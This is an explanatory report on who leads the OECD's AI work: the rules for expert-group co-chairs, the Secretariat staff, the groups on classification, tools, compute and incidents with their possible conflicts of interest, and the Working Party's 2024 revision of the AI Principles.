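# Who leads the OECD's work on AI: the Network of Experts and the Working Party on AI Governance

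## The OECD's AI bodies, their rules for chairs and the staff who run them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation of 38 member countries. It gathers data, compares national policies and negotiates common standards on subjects from tax to education. In 2016 it held a forum on the future of artificial intelligence, and in May 2019 its members adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has since built a network of outside experts, a working party of national officials and a specialised staff to help countries put the Principles into practice.

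The OECD's permanent staff, known as the Secretariat, select the experts who co-chair its advisory groups. These co-chairs are part-time volunteers. The working party's chair represents a government and takes the post with the agreement of other governments. The Secretariat organises the meetings of both kinds of group and drafts the reports.

### From the Council down to the expert groups

Committees do much of the OECD's work. The OECD has more than 300 committees, expert groups and working groups, in which around 40,000 people take part each year. The top body is the OECD Council, where ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission make the organisation's decisions. In 1982 the Council set up a committee for information and communications policy, which has changed its name several times and has been called the Digital Policy Committee since 2024. The committee's members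 are delegates from member and partner countries.

One of the committee's subsidiary bodies, the Working Party on AI Governance, oversees its work on AI. According to the OECD, governments nominate the Working Party's members, who are mostly the officials responsible for AI policy at home. Four outside constituencies also take part: business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. The expert groups of the OECD Network of Experts on AI, or ONE AI, sit below the Working Party and advise it, but have no official standing of their own.

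The OECD built this structure from the bottom up, as its own chronology and the network's terms of reference show:

- **2018 to February 2019:** Wonki Min of Korea chairs a temporary expert group, which prepares the proposal behind the AI Principles.
- **May 2019:** OECD countries adopt the Principles. G20 leaders endorse a version drawn from them a month later.
- **July 2019:** The digital committee agrees to create ONE AI, which first meets in early 2020.
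- **March 2022:** The committee turns one of the network's groups, on national AI policies, into the Working Party.
- **July 2024:** The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an initiative that governments launched in 2020, joins its work to the OECD's.

Two of these bodies have used the abbreviation AIGO. It first referred to the temporary expert group of 2018, and since 2022 it has referred to the Working Party, a standing body of governments. Its meaning in a biography therefore depends on the date. Even official texts sometimes misuse the name. In the concept note for the 2024 merger, GPAI (2024) wrote of the "AIGO and GPAI Expert communities joining forces", although the experts joining GPAI's belonged to ONE AI.

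The OECD lists 55 members of the 2018 group. Of these, 33 belonged to the delegations of governments or the European Commission, nine came from the four outside constituencies, and 13 were invited experts, among them Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Two subgroups, one on what AI is and one on the life cycle of an AI system, each had two co-moderators. Min, a vice-minister in Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, led the experts and also chaired the digital committee, the committee of governments that had convened them. Holding both posts was unusual by later standards, and the rules of the network that followed do not give expert-group co-chairs such double authority.

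### The rules for co-chairs

The OECD (2024) posted the terms of reference for ONE AI on 17 July 2024. Under these terms, expert groups are advisory, their participants do not represent the OECD, and they do not make official decisions or issue official guidance on its behalf.

Each group has two or more co-chairs. The Secretariat nominates them, then selects them in consultation with member countries and, where appropriate, with relevant experts. The OECD asks for diversity of nationality and gender among them, and for a balance between government, the private sector and civil society. The rules don't provide for election by the group's members, set a term of office or define "consultation". A government can object to a nominee, but the rules don't give it a veto.

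Co-chairs commit three to five hours a month to preparing meetings with the Secretariat. They also moderate every session, track whether the group is producing what it promised, answer queries and, where appropriate, present the work to the Digital Policy Committee and the Working Party. The OECD does not pay them and covers their travel only in exceptional cases. Groups meet by video for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, so a co-chair spends perhaps 10 to 13 hours a year in sessions and 36 to 60 hours preparing for them. That adds up to about two working weeks a year at most, which is too little time to write a long policy report.

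Co-chairs have more say over who takes part. Each member country and each of the four outside constituencies may nominate up to two experts per group as members. The Secretariat passes the nominations to the co-chairs, who decide whom to invite. Co-chairs can therefore turn down a government's nominee, whereas the chair of an official committee cannot turn down a national delegate. Co-chairs and the Secretariat can also bring in people whom nobody nominated, to fill a gap in expertise or to balance the group.

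Membership lasts one year and can be renewed. At the end of each year the co-chairs consider each expert's interest, attendance and participation, and they may remove an expert solely because the group's aims have changed. The text is not quite consistent about who decides on renewal. One passage leaves it to the co-chairs, while another requires agreement between them and the Secretariat, which also keeps the attendance record.

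The Secretariat prepares agendas in consultation with the co-chairs, takes notes, and drafts the meeting summaries and reports. The reports "should accurately reflect the deliberations and choices of the expert groups", and the Secretariat may also present them to the committee and the Working Party. Co-chairs can influence a report by shaping the agenda, steering the discussion and commenting on drafts. The rules describe their role as "helping the Secretariat" to set a group's strategic direction.

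### Consensus in a divided group

Co-chairs aim for full consensus but may settle for rough consensus. The OECD defines full consensus as no one in the group speaking against a deliverable or recommendation, either in the last meetings or through official channels. Rough consensus means that a broad majority of participants, "at least 50% plus 1", agrees.

Suppose a group has 60 participants, about as many as the expert group on AI futures, which began with 54 experts and three co-chairs (OECD, *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary*, 2023). They are considering a draft that recommends that governments require companies to report serious AI failures. If 20 people praise the draft and the other 40 say nothing, the group has full consensus, because full consensus requires only that nobody objects. If one person objects and the other 59 agree, the group has only rough consensus.

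Half of 60 plus one is 31, so a split of 31 to 29 meets the numerical test for rough consensus, though few people would call it a broad majority. At 30 to 30 there is no consensus of either kind. A report can still appear, because the Secretariat may use the discussion in its own output if it stays neutral and factual about the disagreement.

Support for a draft is harder to count when some participants don't respond. Suppose 25 participants support the draft, five oppose it and 30 never respond. If only declared supporters count, the draft is six short of the 31 it needs. If silence counts as assent, as it does in the definition of full consensus, the draft has 55. The rules do not specify which method applies, and they describe no ballot. They also set no quorum; the co-chairs judge at the start of each meeting whether enough people have come. In a close case, how the co-chairs and the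 Secretariat interpret the discussion could therefore matter more than the threshold. Observers probably count too, since the OECD uses "participants" for both members and observers and draws no practical distinction between them except when seats at a physical meeting are short.

Many of the experts work for companies or organisations with a stake in the advice, and the groups include them deliberately. Under the terms of reference, everyone should therefore avoid conflicts of interest and the appearance of them. Participants must immediately report any real or perceived conflict to the Secretariat and the co-chairs, who together handle it case by case. The person concerned can then withdraw from the relevant discussions or appoint a temporary replacement.

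This conflict-of-interest rule is light, since withdrawal is optional and the terms require no public register of interests. A co-chair with a conflict would also report it to the Secretariat and to a fellow co-chair. Under a separate standard, experts are expected to exercise judgment irrespective of their own interests and those of the body that appointed them. This is a lot to ask of people whose places usually depend on their current jobs, since they must notify the OECD when they change employer and may lose their seats. In practice, protection against conflicts of interest comes mostly from the mix of experts and from governments' review of their work.

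### Chairs who come from governments

In the OECD's official bodies, the chair and vice-chairs, together called the Bureau, come from the national delegations and direct the staff. In the Regulatory Policy Committee, for example, Bureau members generally serve two to three years, meet the Secretariat before each committee meeting and direct it on management and on planning the programme of work, according to the OECD's page *The Regulatory Policy Committee Bureau*. In June 2024 the Bureau of the Working Party on AI Governance consisted of 13 countries and the European Union, with the Slovak Republic as chair.

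The merger with GPAI extended this arrangement. Under the concept note, the partnership's main working body is a Plenary of all member countries, which chooses its chair or co-chairs each year by consensus. The countries that chair the Plenary also chair the ministerial Council. Ministers Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of Korea co-chaired the Council's meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 (GPAI, 2026). Malta and Saudi Arabia joined the partnership that month, bringing it to 46 countries.

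GPAI's plan also called for merging its experts with ONE AI into a single expert community, which the OECD now says has over 500 specialists. Co-chairs of the community's working groups may attend the Plenary as observers, where they can speak but not take part in decisions. The plan also gave them seats on a Steering Group, which prepares business between Plenary meetings but makes no decisions.

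The Secretariat drafts a report's outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary for comment. It then writes the full text in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary approves the report before publication. Governments can therefore change a report at two stages and can withhold it from publication. The Plenary sees the experts' contribution mainly through text that the staff wrote.

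Experts do not need the Plenary's approval to carry out projects outside the official programme and publish them under a separate, affiliated brand. Member countries get three weeks to comment before publication. The partnership's budget does not pay for such work, so this option is most useful to experts with their own money or the backing of a national institute.

### Audrey Plonk and Karine Perset

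The Secretariat selects the co-chairs and drafts the reports, so its managers influence the work more continuously than any volunteer does. Two of these managers have overseen the work for most of its history.

Audrey Plonk, an American, worked on digital security at the OECD in 2007, including malicious software and the protection of critical infrastructure. She then spent more than ten years at the chipmaker Intel, leading a global team of policy specialists covering subjects such as AI and autonomous driving, and advising the company on China. According to the OECD's *Audrey Plonk* profile, she returned in 2019 to head the Digital Economy Policy Division, the part of the staff that served the digital committee, and ran it until 2023. Her responsibilities covered two committees and six working parties, so AI was one subject among many. The OECD launched ONE AI and created the Working Party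 while she ran the division.

Plonk then became one of two deputy directors of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, under its director, Jerry Sheehan. Her portfolio covers AI and emerging technologies, data governance, online safety and security, and connectivity. The OECD's profile lists the post as current. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives her the same title in *Audrey Plonk* (2026), an entry dated 17 July 2026.

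Karine Perset has been closer to the daily work. At the time of the OECD's 2022 digital ministerial, she headed the AI unit in Plonk's division and ran ONE AI and the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the organisation's public website of AI policies and data. She is Franco-American, and was earlier counsellor to the directorate's head and an adviser to the committee through which governments take part in ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names.

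The AI staff later got their own division, for AI and emerging digital technologies. Perset was its acting head by April 2025, as SCAI's *Karine Perset* (2025) shows, and still held that role in September. In January 2026 Sara Rendtorff-Smith, previously a technology adviser at Denmark's mission to the United Nations, took over as head. As of late November 2026, the OECD's *Karine Perset* page listed Perset as deputy head.

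Perset's page still lists her as overseeing the Observatory, GPAI and the experts, and the OECD describes Rendtorff-Smith's remit in almost the same words. Their official descriptions don't make clear how the two divide the work. The OECD also links Perset to five expert groups, including those on compute, incidents and AI futures, which is probably more than any volunteer co-chair.

Kevin Werbach interviewed Perset while she was acting head, for *Karine Perset* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Road to Accountable AI. According to the programme's summary, she thinks the OECD is particularly good at bringing governments, experts and other interested groups together around evidence. She argues for doing this internationally because similar algorithms run in many sectors and countries, so their risks are shared, and because countries may repeat one another's mistakes without aligned safeguards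 and compatible standards.

On this view, the OECD can contribute shared tools. Perset's examples were a common framework for reporting AI incidents and more than 250 indicators of countries' progress in investment, research, infrastructure and skills. These tools do not give the OECD power to compel a government or a company, but the people who design them have considerable influence, because the choice of indicators affects which countries look advanced and which problems get attention. The main difficulty, which Perset also named, is that national approaches to AI differ and someone has to reconcile them before a common tool is of much use.

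## The co-chairs of four expert groups: classification, trustworthy AI tools, compute and incidents

The common framework for reporting AI incidents, which Perset gave as an example, came from an expert group with outside co-chairs. That group and three others, on classifying AI systems, tools for trustworthy AI and computing capacity, produced six main reports between 2021 and 2025. Over time, sixteen people co-chaired the four groups, and five of them worked for companies. OECD staff led the drafting of at least four of the six reports, one of them jointly with a consultant.

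### Classification: a questionnaire about AI systems

More than 60 experts took part in the classification group, which first met in February 2020. After a public consultation in June 2021, the OECD (2022) published the group's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* in February 2022. The co-chairs were Marko Grobelnik of the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia; Dewey Murdick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University; and Jack Clark, by then at the AI developer Anthropic.

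The framework is in effect a long questionnaire. Users describe one AI system, in the setting where someone actually uses it, under five headings that the OECD calls dimensions. The OECD worked through several examples, including a system that banks use to score loan applicants:

| Dimension | Subject of the questions | Some answers for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Users, people affected, ways to opt out, effects on rights and well-being | The user is a bank employee, an "amateur" in AI; consumers cannot opt out; possible effects on equality and the right to property |
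| Economic Context | Sector, business purpose, scale, importance to essential services | Finance; for profit; broad deployment; a disruption would affect essential services |
| Data & Input | Origin, ownership and quality of the data | Experts' rules, applicants' details and payment histories; data on identified people; quality unknown |
| AI Model | How the model works and how developers built it | A mix of statistics and human-written rules; proprietary |
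| Task & Output | What the system does and how independently it acts | Forecasting; low autonomy |

A regulator who read these answers would learn that the system handles data about identifiable people, that borrowers cannot avoid it and that the quality of its data is unknown. The regulator would still have to decide how strictly to treat the system, because the framework does not score systems or sort them into risk classes. The OECD planned to develop a risk-assessment tool later.

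Some of the technical answers are hard to use. The credit-scoring example gives "Yes" as the answer to whether the system contains one model or several, and it lists human language technologies as the main application area, which is odd for a credit score. When the OECD tested the framework in an online survey, respondents classified systems much more consistently on people and economic context than on the technical dimensions, where they left many blanks. Outsiders seldom have the information those questions require. Even so, two British health bodies, the medicines regulator MHRA and the treatment-assessment institute NICE, were already adapting the framework to sort technologies for review.

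Perset led the drafting of the classification framework. According to its acknowledgements, three of her OECD colleagues, four outside experts and all three co-chairs researched and drafted key sections. The OECD does not credit co-chairs with drafting its two compute reports or its paper on incident definitions.

### Tools for trustworthy AI: two sets of co-chairs

The group on trustworthy AI replaced most of its co-chairs partway through its work. When the OECD published *Tools for Trustworthy AI* in 2021, the co-chairs were Adam Murray of the US State Department, Carolyn Nguyen, director of technology policy at Microsoft, and Barry O'Brien, a government affairs executive at IBM. Murray also chaired ONE AI as a whole and was a US delegate to the committee that approved the report. His roles overlapped in a similar way to Wonki Min's in 2018, but to a lesser degree.

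By the time the group completed its mandate in early 2023, O'Brien's co-chairs were Nozha Boujemaa, who directed digital ethics and responsible AI at IKEA Retail, and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The OECD's *Working Group on Tools & Accountability* page lists only these three, so a reader could easily credit them with the 2021 report by mistake.

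The report began with a survey in June 2020, which drew 75 submissions. The private sector sent 51% of them and the public sector 7%. Each expert reviewed a random batch of six to eight. The experts found the submissions hard to compare because some described reusable tools and others only a use of AI, such as detecting fraud. The group therefore concentrated on tools that others could reuse. It sorted them into technical tools, such as software that checks a model for bias; procedural tools, such as guidelines for managers; and educational tools, such as training courses.

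The resulting framework describes each tool in a standard format, with fields for its origin, intended users, the resources it needs and the incentives to adopt it. It includes no test of quality, so weak and strong tools can appear side by side. The group later used the framework to build a public catalogue.

The OECD did not name the report's drafters. According to the foreword, the government committee approved the paper on 15 April 2021, and the experts agreed on the draft nearly three weeks later, on 5 May. One of the dates may be a mistake. If both are right, the experts agreed too late to affect the approval.

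### Compute: from NVIDIA's questions to a policy blueprint

"Compute" is the hardware and software needed to train and run AI systems, including processors, storage and networks. Before the compute group existed, the OECD wrote in the concept note *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020) that Keith Strier, vice president of worldwide AI initiatives at the AI chip company NVIDIA, "has indicated interest in co-chairing the task force". OECD staff planned to look for another co-chair with complementary expertise and to invite NVIDIA's competitors Intel and AMD, large cloud companies, and public bodies such as the US National Science Foundation.

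In *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, Strier (2021) set out three questions for governments: how much AI compute they have, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough for their plans. Strier wanted the task force to produce a way of measuring compute, a benchmarking tool and a model for judging whether a country has enough. Experts had not agreed on what counts as domestic compute, which was one obstacle. Whether an American-owned data centre in France counts as French capacity, for example, depends on whether location or control matters more.

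In an interview for VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs*, Clark, a member of the task force at its launch, compared the job to measuring electricity or oil. Perset told VentureBeat that some countries were investing heavily without being well informed.

The work continued in the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, which met every three to four weeks from April 2021. Sana Khareghani, head of the UK's Office for AI, and Satoshi Matsuoka, director of a supercomputing centre at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, co-chaired it from October 2021 to early 2022. Strier, Clark and Jennifer Tyldesley of the UK's digital ministry were co-chairs when the group's environmental report was being drafted. Tamsin Heath, also of the ministry, had replaced Tyldesley by the time the report on national capacity came out.

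The OECD's *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022) separates direct from indirect effects. Direct effects come from the energy, water and raw materials used to make, transport, run and scrap equipment, and are mostly harmful. Indirect effects come from what people do with AI and can be helpful or harmful. For example, AI can help balance an electricity grid, or it can encourage people to consume more.

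Most of the report's recommendations concern measurement. Governments lacked common standards and sufficient data, and could not easily separate AI from other computing in the same data centres. Google estimated that machine learning had made up about 15% of its energy use over three years, but few companies published such figures. The OECD also called for more research on effects beyond day-to-day energy use and outside rich countries. Celine Caira of the OECD and Johannes Leon Kirnberger, a consultant, led the drafting.

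The OECD's *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* followed in February 2023. It guides policymakers in writing a national compute plan that considers capacity (how much compute is available and in use), effectiveness (including skilled staff and fair access) and resilience (including security, national control and environmental sustainability). The blueprint lists possible indicators but does not supply the country benchmark that Strier had wanted. According to the OECD, no country yet had enough data on its own capacity.

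A speaker biography from the agency Seoul Speakers credits Strier, who later moved to AMD, with leading the blueprint's development. The OECD's acknowledgements credit Caira with leading its development and drafting, with a contribution from Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Strier may have led the group's discussions, but Caira did most of the writing.

VentureBeat reported at the launch that the task force would leave out the public cloud. OECD staff and researchers from Oxford University Innovation later estimated where public cloud compute for AI is physically located, in a working paper described in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*.

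### Incidents: harm that happened and harm that could

The OECD formally set up its incidents group in January 2023. The co-chairs, none of whom worked for a company, were Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Mark Latonero of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Grobelnik, who had already co-chaired the classification group.

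Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, reviewed more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. Luis Aranda was Perset's colleague at the OECD, and Kevin Paeth of the UL Research Institute did some of the early research and drafting. Their definition of an AI incident requires that the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

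- injury or other damage to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard involves the same causes and harms as an AI incident, but the harm has not happened and events only "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". If a bank's credit-scoring system rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin, in breach of discrimination law, that is an incident. If the bank finds the fault in testing, before anyone has applied for a loan, it is a hazard.

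The definitions are broad enough to cover deliberate misuse, damage to a person's reputation and harm that occurs before release, as when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected material. Perset and Aranda also define a serious incident, which includes any incident that causes a death, and an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. They leave each country to decide which incidents to address and how to judge seriousness.

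The OECD's 2025 paper *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* turns these ideas into a reporting form with 29 criteria for describing an incident. The OECD offers them as a global benchmark that countries can adapt to their own laws. If several governments collected the same details, they could see whether a system that failed in one country was causing similar harm elsewhere. The OECD had proposed a common form of this kind in its 2022 classification framework, and the 2025 paper draws on the work of both the former classification group and the incidents group.

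The OECD thanked the same four co-chairs for their guidance in a post on the reporting framework, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. The leadership in 2026 is less clear, because the OECD's *AI Incidents* page named no chairs as of November 2026 and the incidents experts now belong to the community that the OECD formed with GPAI. OECD staff still run a public monitor of incidents in the news, and in February 2026 the organisation published a study of trends in that data.

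Experts still disagree about what to count as an AI incident, despite the OECD's definitions. On 4 December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious incidents in London, building on an OECD and GPAI workshop in Paris three weeks earlier. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, reported in its summary, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2025), that definitions of AI incidents remained inconsistent. Participants disagreed about near misses, deliberate misuse and gradual effects such as widespread job losses. The OECD's definitions cover misuse, and they treat near misses as hazards. They are less clear about job losses, which may have no single cause and may result from a system working as intended. The wider problem is that laws and standards elsewhere use other definitions.

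### Did companies lead work that affected their own business?

The compute group attracted this worry from the start. When Strier's task force began, the newsletter article *Computation as a National Resource* pointed out that governments like to improve their standard metrics, and that companies selling processing power have an incentive to encourage governments to do this by investing in computing infrastructure. The article did not object, provided that AI researchers got more resources.

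NVIDIA could benefit in this way even if nobody wrote a biased sentence. The OECD's 2020 concept note, Strier's note and both compute reports start from the claim that policymakers had paid too little attention to compute. A government that accepted this claim would start counting its processors and might then decide to buy more. However, the claim may well have been right, and the record does not show whether NVIDIA or the OECD's staff thought of the project first.

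The environmental report does not seem like part of a sales campaign. It says that smaller data sets and simpler models can improve efficiency faster than new physical infrastructure can. It also calls for more research on the damage from manufacturing hardware, which is unlikely to be a priority for a chip company. The report does show a smaller commercial interest. Its summary cites the start-up MosaicML for training neural networks up to seven times faster, and MosaicML's Jonathan Frankle was one of three people who gave the group guidance. The report contains both facts, but its summary does not connect them.

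Of the 26 entries in the tools report's three lists of example tools, five are from IBM and three from Microsoft, the co-chairs' employers. Favouritism is a weak explanation, since Google had four entries and no co-chair. These companies had published many free tools, and private organisations sent in half of the submissions. The OECD also barred experts from reviewing their own organisations' submissions, though this rule did not cover the choice of examples for publication. O'Brien's interests also extended beyond IBM. By 2025 he chaired the AI steering group of Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's work, according to the OECD's *Barry O'Brien* profile.

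Clark's position in the classification group was different because he helped write the text. The framework mainly describes a system in a particular use, so for GPT-3, the language model made by Clark's former employer OpenAI, the OECD advised judging each application separately. A creative-writing tool would then not be treated like one giving medical advice. This approach is reasonable, but it also suits companies that build general-purpose models, since it directs attention to how their customers use the models. There is no evidence that Clark was responsible for this choice.

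Governments have interests too. Perset and Aranda based their definition of an incident partly on the definition of a serious incident then proposed for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, which employed one of the group's co-chairs, had proposed that law. This link between a co-chair's employer and an OECD text is at least as close as any in the compute reports, although American, Japanese and other officials also commented on the drafts.

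The OECD's current conflict-of-interest rules would have helped only a little. They date from July 2024, after five of the six reports had appeared, and an NVIDIA executive can hardly withdraw from every discussion in a group about compute. Protection against conflicts of interest had to come from the other co-chairs, the staff who drafted the reports and the governments that approved them.

Company employees held two of the three co-chair posts in both the tools group and the compute group when the tools report and both compute reports came out. They held none in the incidents group, which dealt with companies' failures. No co-chair came from a trade union. Half of the 16 co-chairs worked for employers based in the United States, and only Matsuoka's employer was outside Europe and North America.

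The AI Futures group, which first met in July 2023, drew its co-chairs more evenly from academia, business and government: Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of Germany's labour ministry. According to the OECD, the group's members agreed at that meeting to respect differing views rather than force a consensus.

The table shows the co-chairs of the four main groups, with the country where each employer has its headquarters.

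| Group | Companies | Governments and public agencies | Research institutes and think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Jack Clark (Anthropic, US) | None | Marko Grobelnik (Jozef Stefan Institute, Slovenia); Dewey Murdick (CSET, US) |
| Tools, 2021 report | Carolyn Nguyen (Microsoft, US); Barry O'Brien (IBM, US) | Adam Murray (State Department, US) | None |
| Tools, at its close in 2023 | Nozha Boujemaa (IKEA Retail, Netherlands); Barry O'Brien (IBM, US) | None | Andrea Renda (CEPS, Belgium) |
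| Compute, all co-chairs to 2023 | Keith Strier (NVIDIA, US); Jack Clark (Anthropic, US) | Sana Khareghani, Jennifer Tyldesley and Tamsin Heath (UK government) | Satoshi Matsuoka (RIKEN, Japan) |
| Incidents | None | Irina Orssich (European Commission, EU); Elham Tabassi (NIST, US); Mark Latonero (White House, US) | Marko Grobelnik (Jozef Stefan Institute, Slovenia) |

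## The Working Party on AI Governance and the 2024 revision of the AI Principles

Unlike the groups on classification, tools, compute and incidents, the OECD's expert group on national AI policies became an official body of governments. The digital committee turned it into the Working Party on AI Governance in March 2022. Two years later the Working Party prepared the first full revision of the AI Principles. Dated records from several levels of the organisation show fairly well which body did what in the revision.

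### From advisory group to official body

The national policies group worked from February 2020 to March 2022. It was co-chaired by András Hlács, a Hungarian official who had also served as a counsellor at Hungary's delegation to the OECD. In 2019 he represented Hungary in the group that drafted the Principles, according to *András Hlács*, a profile from the European Institute of Public Administration. In June 2021 the national policies group published its main report, on how countries were carrying out the Principles' five recommendations to governments.

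Hlács later joined the Secretariat. The OECD's *Andras Hlacs* profile lists him as a policy analyst in its AI unit, and since January 2025 he has coordinated an OECD expert group on AI and public procurement. He has therefore worked on the Principles as a government representative, an expert group co-chair and a staff member, so the three roles are less separate than the OECD's rules suggest.

The OECD attributes the change of status to the growing importance and scope of its AI work. It says the Working Party's mandate covers analysis of national AI policies, AI impact assessment, data on AI trends, and foresight. The Working Party also helps governments apply the OECD's AI standards and promotes them to non-member countries. Its more specific subjects include regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision.

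Under the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), the Working Party is also the "conduit" through which the expert groups feed into the OECD's programme. *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI* (Wyckoff, 2022), a set of slides dated 22 March, showed three such groups when the Working Party began. By December, *OECD & Trustworthy AI* (Perset, 2022) listed four, including new groups on incidents and foresight.

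The Working Party also influences the expert groups. According to the OECD, the plan that members of the AI Futures group discussed at their first meeting in 2023 came from feedback from the Working Party. With the Secretariat, the Working Party also wrote the comments that the OECD (2024) sent to the United Nations' advisory body on AI about that body's interim report.

### Juraj Čorba and the Bureau

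By June 2024 the Slovak Republic chaired the Working Party, represented by Juraj Čorba, a lawyer and senior expert on digital regulation at Slovakia's informatisation ministry. The rest of the Bureau came from Canada, Colombia, Germany, Israel, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Slovenia, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. This list comes from GPAI's merger plan, which does not name the individuals.

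The date of Čorba's election is less clear. The OECD's *Juraj Čorba* profile, written while Slovakia was still negotiating the EU's AI Act, describes him as a member of the Working Party, which suggests that he became chair near the end of those negotiations or after them. A later, undated OECD profile calls him chair of the Working Party and co-chair of GPAI. Neither profile names his predecessor, and the public record does not establish who was chair in late 2026.

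Čorba led Slovakia's expert-level work on two binding texts, the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He also took part in negotiations on the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact and chaired an informal group of European policymakers on general-purpose AI. Within the OECD's network, he belonged to the expert groups on AI futures and on risk and accountability.

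In November 2024 Čorba spoke at Oxford in a discussion announced in the Oxford Martin School's *Allure and limits of global governance of AI* (2024) as a look at what should follow the UN compact. That May he had co-written the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* with Yoichi Iida, chair of the Digital Policy Committee, and Plonk and Perset of the Secretariat. The four argued that countries differ in culture, society and economy, so each should apply common principles in its own way and at a manageable pace. In their view, international agreement can supply shared definitions and keep national rules from conflicting, but how each country writes the principles into its strategies and laws matters more than the principles themselves.

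### A new definition of an AI system

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system six months before the rest of the Principles. Under the 2019 definition, an AI system was a machine-based system that could pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The OECD explained the 2023 changes phrase by phrase:

| Element | 2019 wording | 2023 wording | The OECD's reason |
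|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A developer may program an objective directly, or a system may acquire one from rules or training |
| Input | None | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input, including rules and data, is important to how AI works, and can come from people or machines |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Adds "content" | The Principles clearly cover generative AI, which produces text, images and video |
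| Environment | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Virtual environments are real too, and other international texts use "physical" |
| Variation | "varying levels of autonomy" | Adds "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use, as when voice recognition adapts to its user |

The change to objectives is probably the most important. A chatbot such as ChatGPT acquires its goals partly by imitating human text and partly from people's ratings of its answers, rather than from a complete list that someone wrote. Under the old wording, a company could have argued that such a system had no human-defined objectives and therefore fell outside the Principles, but the new wording removes that argument.

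"Content" adds less than it seems to. The OECD considers it technically a subset of the outputs already listed, and included it for clarity.

The verb "infers" causes more difficulty. In the OECD's explanation, a system infers when it computes an output by passing input through one or more models and their algorithms. An image-recognition network clearly does this. A spreadsheet that adds up invoices also turns input into output by following rules, and whether it infers depends on what counts as a model. The OECD acknowledged that applying such a short definition would raise complex technical questions, and prepared a separate explanatory memorandum.

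Member countries revised the definition quickly because other lawmakers needed one. They had already begun a five-year review of the Principles but agreed to finish the definition first. The OECD wanted the definition to match work under way in the European Union and Japan, and said this would strengthen its position in international AI governance. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported the change mainly as preparation for the AI Act. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention then used the new definition.

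### The changes of May 2024

The full review ended in a report that the OECD (2024) submitted to its Council on 24 April 2024. The report found the Principles "fit for purpose overall" but proposed changes to almost all of them. The table gives the main changes to the five principles for AI actors, the organisations and individuals who play an active part in an AI system's life cycle.

| Principle | Main changes | The OECD's reason |
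|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | Adds environmental sustainability | Its importance had grown considerably since 2019 |
| Human rights and democratic values | Puts the rule of law and privacy in the heading; adds false information and misuse | Generative AI can produce convincing false content, and people can use systems for purposes their designers never intended |
| Transparency and explainability | Adds systems' capabilities, limitations and sources of data | AI actors needed clearer guidance on what to disclose |
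| Robustness, security and safety | Adds ways to override, repair or shut down harmful systems, and to protect the integrity of information | Governments were discussing the risk of humans losing control of AI; false content could damage democracy |
| Accountability | Takes over traceability and risk management from the safety principle; adds responsible business conduct, labour rights and intellectual property | Traceability and risk management apply to every principle; companies must work with their suppliers and users; generative AI had increased concern about intellectual property |

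The OECD also narrowed "bias" to "harmful bias", so companies now have to manage only bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination or that reinforces stereotypes.

The recommendations to governments changed less. They now mention open science and open-source tools, because both had been critical to AI's development. They also include social protection for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and "interoperable" rules, so that different national systems can work together. The definition of an AI system's life cycle became simpler and now includes retiring a system.

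### Who made the changes

For the definition, the order of events was as follows:

- **16 October 2023:** The Digital Policy Committee approves the draft in a joint session with the Working Party.
- **8 November 2023:** The OECD Council adopts it.
- **15 December 2023:** The committee approves the explanatory memorandum, which the Working Party had proposed.

The wider revision followed a similar route. In December 2023 the Working Party's delegates received a questionnaire about how hard the Principles were to apply and whether they were still relevant. The committee, acting through the Working Party, then developed the report and proposed revisions. The Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the new text on 3 May 2024, nine days after the date on the report. The adopted text includes every change the report proposed to the five principles, so the substance was probably settled before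 the ministers met.

The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal text that contains the Principles, credits the committee and the Working Party but does not name individual drafters. The report to the Council gives some clues about where ideas came from. It cites a paper by Perset and two OECD colleagues in support of putting privacy in a heading. It traces the clause on responsible business conduct to discussions in the expert group on risk and accountability, of which Čorba was a member. The changes on privacy and false information match priorities that G7 members had expressed. The report also cites discussions at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 as a reason for the provision on overriding systems.

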